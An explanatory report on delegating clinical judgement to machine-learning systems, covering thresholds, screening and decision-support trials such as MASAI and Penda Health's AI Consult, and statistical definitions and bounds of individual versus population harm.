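# Delegating clinical judgement to machine-learning systems: harm to individual patients and harm across populations

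## What a clinician hands over to a machine-learning system

Machine-learning systems are computer programs that derive their rules from large numbers of past cases instead of following rules written by hand. Hospitals and clinics use them to read X-rays and mammograms, warn when patients are about to get worse, and suggest drugs and doses. A clinician delegates clinical judgement by letting a system's output settle all or part of a decision that the clinician would otherwise reason out. The delegated part can range from a second look at a scan to the entire decision. In many studies these systems make fewer errors on average than clinicians do, but delegating to them can still leave particular patients, groups of patients or a whole population worse off.

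### From past cases to a score, and from a score to an action

To build a breast-screening system, for example, developers gather many thousands of old mammograms for which a biopsy or later follow-up settled whether the woman had cancer. The program starts with a great many adjustable numbers, set more or less at random, and uses them to turn each image into a score. A training procedure compares the score with the known answer and adjusts the numbers to bring the next score slightly closer. After enough rounds, the developers freeze the numbers and test the program on mammograms it has never processed. Nobody specifies what a tumour looks like, which makes the method powerful but also makes its errors hard to foresee. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that such systems can pick up spurious shortcuts from their training cases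 and can fail when the incoming data shift.

Transpara, a commercial program for mammography, gives every examination a score from 1 to 10. Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) explain in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis* that the makers calibrated it so that roughly a tenth of examinations receive each score. Scores of 1 to 7 are low risk, 8 and 9 intermediate, and 10 elevated. A 10 therefore places an examination in roughly the highest-scoring tenth, and does not mean that the woman probably has cancer. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of the program with about 106,000 participants, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women. Even if all those cancers had scored 10, more than 90% of women with that score would have had none.

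Someone has to decide what action a system's score will trigger, and above what threshold. At Linköping University Hospital, two radiologists read every examination that scores above 7, and one reads the rest. In the MASAI trial, a second radiologist read only the examinations that scored above 9. If the same program gave the same mammogram a score of 8, the woman would have two readers at the hospital and one in the trial.

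Two numbers describe how well a test separates ill from healthy people at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of ill people the test flags. Specificity is the share of healthy people it leaves unflagged. Take 1,000 imagined patients, 50 of them ill:

| | Ill | Healthy | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity here is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and specificity is 855 out of 950, or 90%. Even at these rates, 95 of the 135 flagged patients are healthy, because healthy people outnumber ill ones nineteen to one. If the hospital lowers the threshold so that sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to 80%, the system finds 5 more ill patients and raises 95 more false alarms.

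Whether it is worth accepting more false alarms to miss fewer cases depends on how bad the disease is and how unpleasant the follow-up is, and more training data cannot settle the question. A clinician working alone can decide this for each patient, but when a system uses a fixed threshold, the manufacturer or the hospital has already decided it for everybody. Clinicians who rely on such a system hand over this decision too, which is easily overlooked.

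Acceptable sensitivity and specificity depend on the disease. Sánchez reports a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which a system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. That specificity would hardly be acceptable in breast screening, where about ninety women in every thousand would get a false alarm to find about six cancers. In MASAI, specificity was 98.5% both with and without the program.

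### Diagnosis and treatment selection

A diagnosis system, such as Transpara or the retinopathy system, estimates whether a patient has a condition now. A treatment-selection system recommends which treatment, dose or test the patient should get.

AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London for treating sepsis, is of this second sort. Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the patient's own organs. As Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) describe in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, the program takes 48 features from the electronic record and, for each four-hour window, recommends a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), both in broad bands. Its developers trained it on the records of thousands of earlier patients using reinforcement learning, which looks for the sequence of actions with the best eventual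 result. When Habli and colleagues wrote, the developers had evaluated it only on past data, without anyone following its advice.

The two kinds of system differ in how easily anyone can check them. A biopsy can confirm or refute a flag on a mammogram. A recommended dose cannot be checked this way, because nobody observes what a different dose would have done for the same patient. Early-warning systems fall somewhere between the two. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes a model that used wearable sensors to predict deterioration up to 8 to 24 hours before the hospital's standard alerts, while leaving treatment decisions to ward staff.

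### Degrees of delegation

Clinicians delegate least when the system is a second reader, giving an opinion alongside clinicians who do all the work they did before. Screening programmes had human second readers long before they had software. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes the usual routine, in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently and a third settles any disagreement. Software can join as one more reader, as it did in the ScreenTrustCAD study, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises. The radiologists in that study did not see the program's results, and any examination it scored above a preset threshold went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had picked it out. Clinicians keep every judgement they had under this arrangement, because the program can add cases to the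 discussion but cannot remove them.

A background checker is software that runs in the background and reviews the clinician's work. The AI company OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, deployed one for urgent-care visits, and Handler reports fewer diagnostic and treatment errors across tens of thousands of patients. The clinician still takes the history, examines the patient, reaches a diagnosis, chooses the treatment and decides what to do about any warning. But some of the job of watching for errors passes to the software, because a clinician may come to treat the absence of a warning as approval.

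Triage goes further, because the system determines how much human attention each case gets. In Linköping, which uses Transpara for triage, a radiologist still judges every mammogram but no longer chooses which ones get a second opinion. Lyth and colleagues modelled 1,000 women screened every two years from age 40 to 74, and in their model this triage cut human readings from about 35,200 to 23,400. They also modelled a version in which no radiologist would look at low-scoring mammograms and a single radiologist would read the others, and assumed that cancer detection would be 9% lower.

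With a default recommendation, the system proposes a course of action and the clinician accepts or overrides it. AI Clinician would work this way on a ward. Habli and colleagues stress that the clinician still makes the final decision but hands over an important part of the thinking, the interpretation of the data. The clinician's remaining job is largely to spot exceptions. For instance, electronic records don't capture the fluid patients lose through skin and breath, so the program may recommend more fluid when anyone at the bedside can see that the patient already has too much. A clinician might also disregard a wildly abnormal blood result as a probable laboratory error, while the program may treat it as accurate.

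When delegation goes furthest, the system acts without a clinician. The retinopathy system in Sánchez's review produces its result without a specialist reviewing the images at the point of care, though clinicians decide beforehand whom to test and afterwards how to treat. With UpDoc's insulin app, the clinician makes almost all of the judgements in advance. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the doctor defines a treatment plan, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose adjustments, and a language model only conducts the conversation with the patient. Utah is piloting prescription renewals by an AI system from Doctronic.

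Regulators have begun to think in similar steps. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the kind that composes text or images. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) sets out the paper's scale of activity: non-directive, action-directing, action-taking under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous. A second scale ranks how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) places a health risk score near the bottom of the first scale and prescribing medication at the top. The agency's own page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, stresses that the paper is for discussion and proposes no policy. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest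 US doctors' organisation, has taken a firmer position. According to JUCM's *AMA Doubles Down on Limits For Artificial Intelligence*, its delegates want AI in patient care to operate under physician oversight, which on a strict reading leaves little room for fully autonomous devices.

These degrees describe the formal arrangement. A doctor who accepts every default recommendation unread has, for practical purposes, let the system act alone.

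### How widely clinicians use these systems

In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of respondents named at least one use of AI, and a further 9% were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The AMA somewhat overstated use by adding the two groups together in its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026). It reported that 81% of US physicians use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023.

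Most of that use involves little delegation of judgement. The most common application, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care, followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans and notes. Only 17% of physicians used AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. A summary of treatment standards can steer a treatment decision, so 17% probably understates delegation, but it is a much closer estimate than 81%.

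The supply of authorised products has grown faster. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices held 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier (Mesko, 2026, *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*). *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (IntuitionLabs, 2026) reports 42 authorisations in the two decades to 2015 and 335 in 2025. About three quarters of the devices are for radiology.

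The count of listed devices doesn't measure how many hospitals use them, and it leaves out some software. US law exempts certain decision-support programs from device regulation, including programs that make recommendations to professionals who can independently review the basis for them (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). A device's place on the list also doesn't show that patients do better. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026), Lunde searched trial registries and publications for every device cleared by early December 2025 and found three with an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions.

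### Harm to one patient, to a group and to a population

A hypothetical system reads 100,000 chest scans a year for forty hospitals, on its own. A thousand of the patients have lung cancer. The hospitals' radiologists would have missed 200 of these cancers, and the system misses 150.

Individual harm occurs when a particular patient does worse than she would have done otherwise. This can happen even though the total is better. Suppose the radiologists and the system would both miss the same 90 cancers. Then the system finds 110 that the radiologists would have missed, and misses 60 that they would have found. Those 60 patients are worse off if late diagnosis shortens or worsens their lives, and the gain to the other 110 does not help them.

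Harm to a group occurs when patients who have something in common do worse under the system. Suppose a few of the hospitals use older scanners, and the training data included few images from such scanners. These hospitals treat 100 of the 1,000 cancer patients. Radiologists would have missed 20 of these cancers and the system misses 40, while at the other hospitals the misses drop from 180 to 110. Total misses still fall from 200 to 150, so only someone who sorts the results by scanner will notice that patients at the hospitals with older scanners do worse.

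Population-level harm is visible only in outcomes across many patients: in how many are harmed, whether the harms cluster, or who bears them. The patients with the older scanners are an example of harm falling unevenly. More patients would be harmed in total if the system also flagged 2,000 more healthy people a year than the radiologists would have. Each would get another scan, some would get a biopsy, and a few of those biopsied would suffer a collapsed lung. Any one of these referrals would look like reasonable caution, and the damage would be visible only when somebody added up the results. Harms would cluster if a software update in March left the system unable to detect one type of tumour in all forty hospitals in the same week.

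In *High-performance medicine*, a 2019 review in Nature Medicine, Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research, observed that a single doctor's mistake hurts a patient, whereas an algorithm's potential to cause medical injury is vast. He was discussing IBM's Watson for Oncology, a treatment-selection system whose faulty advice included a drug that can cause haemorrhage for a patient with severe bleeding.

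When a tired radiologist overlooks a shadow at the end of a shift, the mistake affects only that patient. A radiologist with a lasting blind spot can repeat the mistake, but only in the images they read, which Lyth and colleagues put at 29 mammograms an hour. A blind spot in the imagined scan reader affects every similar scan at forty hospitals until somebody finds it. This uniformity also makes the problem easier to fix, because one correction reaches all forty hospitals, whereas no hospital can retrain its whole medical staff overnight.

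Topol compares one human mistake with one algorithmic mistake, but doctors make a great many mistakes. Sánchez cites an estimate by Singh and colleagues that diagnostic errors in outpatient care affect about 12 million American adults a year, roughly one in twenty. The scale of an algorithm's possible harm is therefore not by itself a reason to leave the decision with doctors. An algorithm differs from doctors in that a single flaw can cause thousands of its errors, so they tend to occur together and affect the same kinds of patient.

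## What it means for a system to outperform clinicians on average

When researchers report that a system outperforms clinicians, they nearly always mean that it had a better average result, such as a lower error rate, across all the patients or cases in a study. But the result they measure varies widely. The claim may be that the system gives better answers than clinicians on test cases, that it detects more disease in practice, that clinicians who use it make better decisions than those who don't, or that patients end up healthier. News reports tend to treat these four claims as the same, although none of them entails the next.

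Suppose 100 patients with a blood clot in the lungs come to an emergency department, and the doctors there detect 70 of the clots. A system detects 90 when given tidy summaries of the same patients. When it has to use hurried notes during live care, it detects only 75, including 15 of the 30 that the doctors miss. Because the doctors have seen many false alarms, they dismiss nine of those 15 warnings, so the system raises their total from 70 to 76. Four of the six extra patients would have come back the next day, still in time for treatment, so the system benefits only two patients, even though it detected 20 more clots than the doctors when it used the summaries.

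All four claims are true of this imaginary system, though the last is only barely true. If the doctors had dismissed all 15 warnings, the system would still have given better answers and detected more clots, but it would not have changed any decisions or helped any patients.

### Better answers on test cases

Most recent claims of superiority concern large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, tested OpenAI's o1 models in six experiments. The one closest to real practice used the records of 76 randomly chosen patients from the emergency department of a Boston teaching hospital. The model and two senior physicians read the same text at three points in each patient's stay and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing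 who or what had written them, and they almost never managed to guess. These are the shares of lists that contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it:

| | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

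At triage, when the least information is available, the model was right about 51 patients, one physician about 42, and the other about 38. By admission, the model's lead over the better physician had fallen to two patients, and the differences at that stage were not statistically significant.

This is good evidence that the model reads a medical record well, but weaker evidence about emergency medicine, because both physicians were specialists in internal medicine and neither could see or hear the patient. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency doctors often have to decide how urgently to treat someone and where to send them, which is a different task from naming the disease. In another of their experiments, which used teaching cases, the model's list typically included 92% of the diagnoses too dangerous to miss, not significantly more than doctors' lists did. The preprint,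 *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), made stronger claims than the version in *Science*, which dropped the word "superhuman".

A list of diagnoses does no harm until somebody acts on it, so Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, scored recommended actions. They took 100 real questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford and listed possible tests, drugs, referrals and other steps for each, 4,249 in all. A panel of 29 physicians rated how much harm each step would do if a doctor wrongly took or omitted it. The researchers then tested 31 language models on the cases.

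The worst model made at least one severely harmful error in 22.2% of cases, and the best in 8.7%. Omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test, made up 76.6% of the severe errors. More caution does not always make a model safer, because models that recommended only what was firmly justified tended to leave out things the patient needed. Safety was highest at a moderate level of restraint.

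For comparison, the researchers scored an imaginary adviser that reassures every patient and recommends nothing else. It made a severe error in about 29 of the 100 cases. Every model made severe errors in fewer cases than that, so by this measure they all did better than doing nothing. However, the two worst models did worse on total severe errors, with about 40 against the adviser's 29, because they made more than one in some cases.

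Wu and colleagues compared the models with human doctors on a smaller scale. Ten internists each answered ten cases, drawn from 30 of the 100, using the internet and reference works but no AI. On a safety score that weights errors by severity, the best model beat the internists by 9.7 percentage points, and the internists beat the weakest models by 19.2. A hospital therefore can't infer much about its own model from the statement that "AI" is safer than a generalist. It also can't rely on a model's results on other tests, which correlated only moderately with safety. OpenAI and its competitors have since replaced most of the models in both studies, and the newer ones may well do better, although a model's age did not predict its safety among the 31.

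Even a perfect score on such cases would not show how a system performs in a clinic. Somebody had already questioned the patient, decided what to write down and, for many of the test sets, tidied up the notes. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this preparation may inflate the models' scores.

### Better detection in practice

Breast screening provides the strongest evidence for the second claim. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results of MASAI, the Swedish trial of the AI program Transpara. The researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the usual reading by two radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The program sorted mammograms for reading by one radiologist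 or two and marked suspicious areas, as Lund University explains.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers: those that doctors diagnose between two screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last one, after screening failed to find them. A programme can raise its detection rate by picking up harmless abnormalities, whereas an interval cancer is a real one that got through. Per 1,000 women, with the detection rates from Sánchez:

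| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Total | 7.95 | 6.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Sensitivity here is the first row divided by the third, allowing for rounding. It rose by almost seven percentage points while specificity stayed the same, so detecting the extra cancers did not lead to more false alarms. Radiologists also did 44% less reading, a considerable benefit where they are scarce.

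The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation, though, because the formula counts every additional cancer found at screening as a success. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Because women were randomly assigned to the two groups, both should have started with about the same amount of cancer. If all the additional cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers would also have fallen by about 1.4. The other 1.2 must be some mixture of cancers that would have surfaced more than two years later, cancers that would never have troubled the woman (overdiagnosis) and luck.

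The fall in interval cancers could be due to chance. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test for non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. The upper end of the interval falls just inside that margin. The trial therefore shows that replacing many second readings with software did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, but it doesn't show that the software lowered the rate, although the AI group did have fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48).

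The trial compared radiologists who had the program with radiologists who worked in pairs, not the program alone with radiologists. Radiologists who have the program can do better than pairs even if the program is a worse reader than a radiologist. Suppose a radiologist finds 75 of 100 cancers and a program finds only 60, but those 60 include 15 of the 25 that the radiologist misses. Together they can find 90. A program that finds 80, including all of the radiologist's 75, can add only five. How well a system performs alone therefore doesn't determine how much it helps a clinician.

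A system can also find more disease without making patients healthier. Sánchez describes a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients in which software that highlights suspicious growths on the screen raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the gain was in adenomas smaller than a centimetre. The researchers did not measure whether fewer patients later developed bowel cancer, and the Swedish trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

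### Better decisions by people who use the system

Physicians who can consult a more accurate diagnostic system may still perform well below it. Brodeur and colleagues reproduce results from two earlier experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4. On six difficult diagnostic cases, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, physicians without it scored 74%, and physicians who could consult it scored 76%. On five cases about how to manage a patient, GPT-4 alone scored 42%, physicians without it scored 34%, and physicians who could use it scored 41%. GPT-4's lead over unaided physicians was 18 points in the first experiment and 8 in the second, while access to it raised physicians' scores by 2 points and 7 points. With so few cases the exact figures mean little, but they don't support the idea that a bigger lead brings a bigger benefit.

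Patients who consult a chatbot themselves face a similar problem. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) describes a randomised trial led by the Oxford Internet Institute, in which 1,298 lay people worked through medical scenarios that doctors had helped to write. The chatbots did well when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, but people who used the same chatbots made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an ordinary internet search. In a test, the model receives all the relevant facts, whereas a lay user has to guess which facts are relevant and then work out which part of the reply to act on.

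The fullest evidence on decisions in real practice comes from Penda Health, a Kenyan chain of clinics. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for about three years and work without a doctor beside them. Penda gave the officers AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and researchers have studied it three times.

In the first version, a clinical officer pressed a button to get comments on the notes so far. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed the notes from before and after the advice for 1,469 such visits from 2024. The advice included something potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and in 67 of those, some or all of the harmful advice appeared in the final notes. The original notes contained a risk to the patient in 547 visits. After the advice, clinicians removed 118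 of these risks, 67 fully and 51 partly.

On this count the tool did more good than harm. But clinicians took up 58% of the harmful advice and only about 22% of the beneficial advice. At least part of this gap can be explained by the kind of harmful advice the tool gave. When the researchers reviewed the harmful advice they had classed as major, they found that most of it consisted of omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. Clinicians can follow advice of that kind by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means changing the plan, and in 62% of visits they changed nothing. The review had no comparison group, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the risks clinicians would have noticed unaided. At follow-up, they found no patient who had been harmed by the bad advice.

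Penda then rebuilt the tool into its current form, a background checker. It checks the notes as the clinician types and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red signal before going on. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had given the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

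In absolute terms, the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. The improvement is substantial, but these figures imply that the raters still found fault with the treatment in about 49% of visits with the tool, compared with about 57% without it.

The reduction in treatment errors also depended on more than the model. In the first month, errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance. Clinicians who could see red warnings left them unresolved almost as often as colleagues who couldn't. Penda then sped up the software, appointed enthusiasts in each clinic to coach the others, and began showing clinicians how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The reduction reached 13% only after these changes. The underlying model was GPT-4o throughout, so no test of the model alone could have predicted the difference.

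The size of the effect is uncertain. The raters saw only the notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings more than it improves the care. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI also paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. But the later randomised trial, which the Gates Foundation funded, also found a benefit. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they would judge the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, while the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. It is now fairly well established that Penda's clinicians make better decisions with AI Consult.

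### Better outcomes for patients

That trial mainly tested whether patients did better too. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. The trial counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient had come back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death.

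Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). An odds ratio, the usual way to compare such figures, divides the odds of failure with the tool by the odds without it, so a number below 1 favours the tool. The raw odds ratio was 1.08, slightly against the tool, but adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians changed it to 0.77, in the tool's favour.

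It may seem suspicious that an adjustment can turn a result round, but it happens easily when the two groups are spread unevenly over places with different failure rates. Take two imaginary clinics, A with sicker patients and B with healthier ones:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 25 of 500 (5.0%) |
| Clinic B | 4 of 500 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
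| Both | 44 of 1,500 (2.9%) | 35 of 1,500 (2.3%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth in each clinic, yet it looks harmful in the combined figures because two thirds of the patients with the tool attended the clinic where more treatments fail with or without it. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within the same clinic and then pools the comparisons.

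The Kenyan trial was certainly uneven enough for this. The researchers had randomised clinicians rather than patients, and some clinics ended up with far more of one group. At the Zimmerman clinic 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues do not spell out why their raw and adjusted figures diverge, but the uneven clinics are the likeliest reason. Their estimates for individual clinics favoured the tool in 14 of the 16, as one would expect if the raw totals were misleading. (This is less impressive than it sounds, since the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of them all.)

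The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but its 95% confidence interval, 0.55 to 1.08, still includes the possibility of no benefit. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. A halving now looks unlikely, but a smaller benefit remains quite possible.

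Readers of the publicity could have come away with opposite impressions of the tool's effect. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gives the raw treatment failure rates, 2.2% with the tool and 2.0% without. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which restates the adjusted odds ratio. Both are accurate, and both add that the difference was not statistically significant.

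The trial also found that spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the model cost about 4 cents. Fourteen patients with the tool died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 without it, and the reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. These events were too rare to establish that the tool is safe. A co-author told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference in treatment failures.

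Clearly better decisions made little visible difference partly because clinicians often did not take the advice. When the expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings, it found that clinicians had followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases. Another reason is that much of primary care deals with illnesses that clear up by themselves, as Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham statement. A patient with a cold will usually be well in two weeks, with or without a needless antibiotic.

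A measure like this one would also miss some real benefits. A Penda clinical officer told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She was about to treat him for a cold when a yellow warning prompted her to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the warning she would have sent him home, and if the cold had cleared up within two weeks, a follow-up call could easily have recorded his treatment as a success.

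## Harm to one patient and harm on average

The best estimate from the trial at Penda's clinics was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. This is a net figure, so it would be the same whether the tool had prevented five failures and caused none, or prevented fifteen and caused ten. Researchers disagree about whether that difference should matter to someone choosing between a clinician and a system, and much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm.

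### Two definitions of harm

Under the counterfactual definition, a choice harms a patient if she does worse than she would have done under the alternative. Under the interventionist definition, a choice is harmful if patients with the same known features do worse on average than they would under the alternative.

Suppose a doctor gives penicillin to a woman with pneumonia, and she dies of an allergy that nobody knew she had. Another antibiotic would have saved her. The doctor's choice harmed her in the counterfactual sense, but not in the interventionist sense, provided that penicillin works best on average for patients with her known features. If her record had listed the allergy, the choice would have been harmful in both senses. A choice can also be harmful only in the interventionist sense, as when a doctor carelessly picks an inferior drug for a patient who happens to respond only to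 that drug.

Statisticians write these definitions in terms of potential outcomes. Let Y(0) be the outcome a patient would have if clinicians chose her treatment, and Y(1) the outcome she would have if the system chose it. Each is 1 if she does well and 0 if she does badly. Every patient has both values, although only one of them ever comes about. Let L stand for the features known before the decision, such as age and test results, and l for one particular set of them. E[ ] means an average, and the upright bar means "among patients with". Letting the system choose is then

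- counterfactually harmful to a patient if Y(1) < Y(0), which here can only mean that Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0;
- interventionally harmful to patients with features l if E[Y(1) | L = l] < E[Y(0) | L = l].

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, compare the two definitions. They count a feature as relevant only if the decision-maker can use it to tell which option is better on average. A blood type in the record is therefore irrelevant until someone learns how it bears on the choice.

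### What a randomised trial leaves open

Suppose a trial compares a treatment-selection system with clinicians, and is so large that chance doesn't affect the result. In the trial, 10% of patients do badly when clinicians choose the treatment, compared with 8% when the system chooses. Switching to the system therefore means 2,000 fewer bad outcomes per 100,000 patients.

Randomisation makes the two groups alike, so each group shows how the other would have fared on average. But every patient belongs to only one group, and nobody sees how that patient would have fared in the other. If somebody could see both outcomes, they could fill in this table:

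| | Does badly under the system | Does well under the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does badly under clinicians | B | S (saved by switching) | 10,000 |
| Does well under clinicians | H (harmed by switching) | the rest | 90,000 |
| Total | 8,000 | 92,000 | 100,000 |

The trial supplies the totals but none of the four numbers inside. The top row gives B + S = 10,000, and the left-hand column gives B + H = 8,000. Subtracting one from the other leaves S − H = 2,000, so switching always saves 2,000 more patients than it harms. The left-hand column also means that H = 8,000 − B. B cannot be less than zero, so H cannot be more than 8,000. Nothing in the totals stops B from being as high as 8,000, in which case H is zero. The number harmed can therefore lie anywhere from 0 to 8,000, and the number saved anywhere from 2,000 to 10,000. All of the following would produce exactly the same trial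 result:

| | Badly either way (B) | Harmed (H) | Saved (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who does badly under the system would also do badly under clinicians | 8,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| A patient's two outcomes are unrelated | 800 | 7,200 | 9,200 |
| Nobody does badly under both | 0 | 8,000 | 10,000 |

Enrolling more patients would not narrow the bounds. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) proves that bounds of this kind are the tightest the data allow, even with unlimited data. The true number is probably some way below 7,200, because frail patients tend to do badly whoever chooses their treatment. No trial can test that assumption, because it can't observe both outcomes for the same patient.

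More information about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose 5,000 of them are very ill, and 4,500 of these do badly under clinicians and 4,000 under the system. Only 500 of the very ill do well under clinicians, so switching to the system can harm at most 500 of them. It can harm at most 4,000 of the other patients, the number who do badly under the system. The upper limit on the number harmed falls from 8,000 to 4,500.

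Information about patients can also raise the lower limit on the number harmed. If bad outcomes among 10,000 patients with kidney disease rise from 1,000 under clinicians to 1,300 under the system, switching to the system must have harmed at least 300 of them. Interventionist harm to a group therefore proves counterfactual harm to some of its members, but it doesn't show which ones.

The most useful figure is often the number of patients for whom the system and the clinicians would choose different treatments. A switch can harm only patients whose treatment it changes, and Kallus's bounds take this into account. If the two would choose the same treatment for 94,000 of the 100,000 patients, at most 6,000 can be saved or harmed. Since the saved outnumber the harmed by 2,000, switching can harm at most 2,000 and save at most 4,000. To count these disagreements, a hospital needs clinicians to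 record their own choice before they see the system's.

Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that researchers can learn still more about individuals by combining a trial with records of what happened when patients chose for themselves. In a much-debated invented example of theirs, a drug lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points among women and among men. It kills none of the women, but it saves 49% of the men and kills 21%. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) rework the example in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*. Their figures imply the following for every 100 men:

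| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|
| 70 men who would choose the drug | 21 | 70 |
| 30 men who would refuse it | 30 | 9 |
| All 100 men | 51 | 79 |

The trial alone gives only the bottom row. With the records of free choice, the other two can be worked out as well, and they show that the drug saves 49 of the men who want it and kills 21 of those who don't. These counts are exact only because everyone dies in two of the cells, which would be extraordinary in real medicine. Sarvet and Stensrud also point out that an interventionist can use the same records. Once a man has been asked, what he would choose is a known feature, and the drug is plainly harmful on average to men who would refuse it. They prove that with both kinds of data, the interventionist and counterfactual approaches detect harm in exactly the same cases. The example therefore shows that people's own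 choices can carry information missing from their records, but not that using this information requires the counterfactual definition.

### Counting disagreements in diagnosis

For diagnosis systems, researchers can fill in much of the table directly, because a clinician and a system can read the same scan. The imaginary scan reader described earlier missed 150 of 1,000 lung cancers, and the radiologists missed 200. From those totals alone, the number of cancers that the system missed but the radiologists found could be anywhere from 0 to 150. Researchers can count these cases once both have read every scan and follow-up has shown who had cancer. In this example, there were 60.

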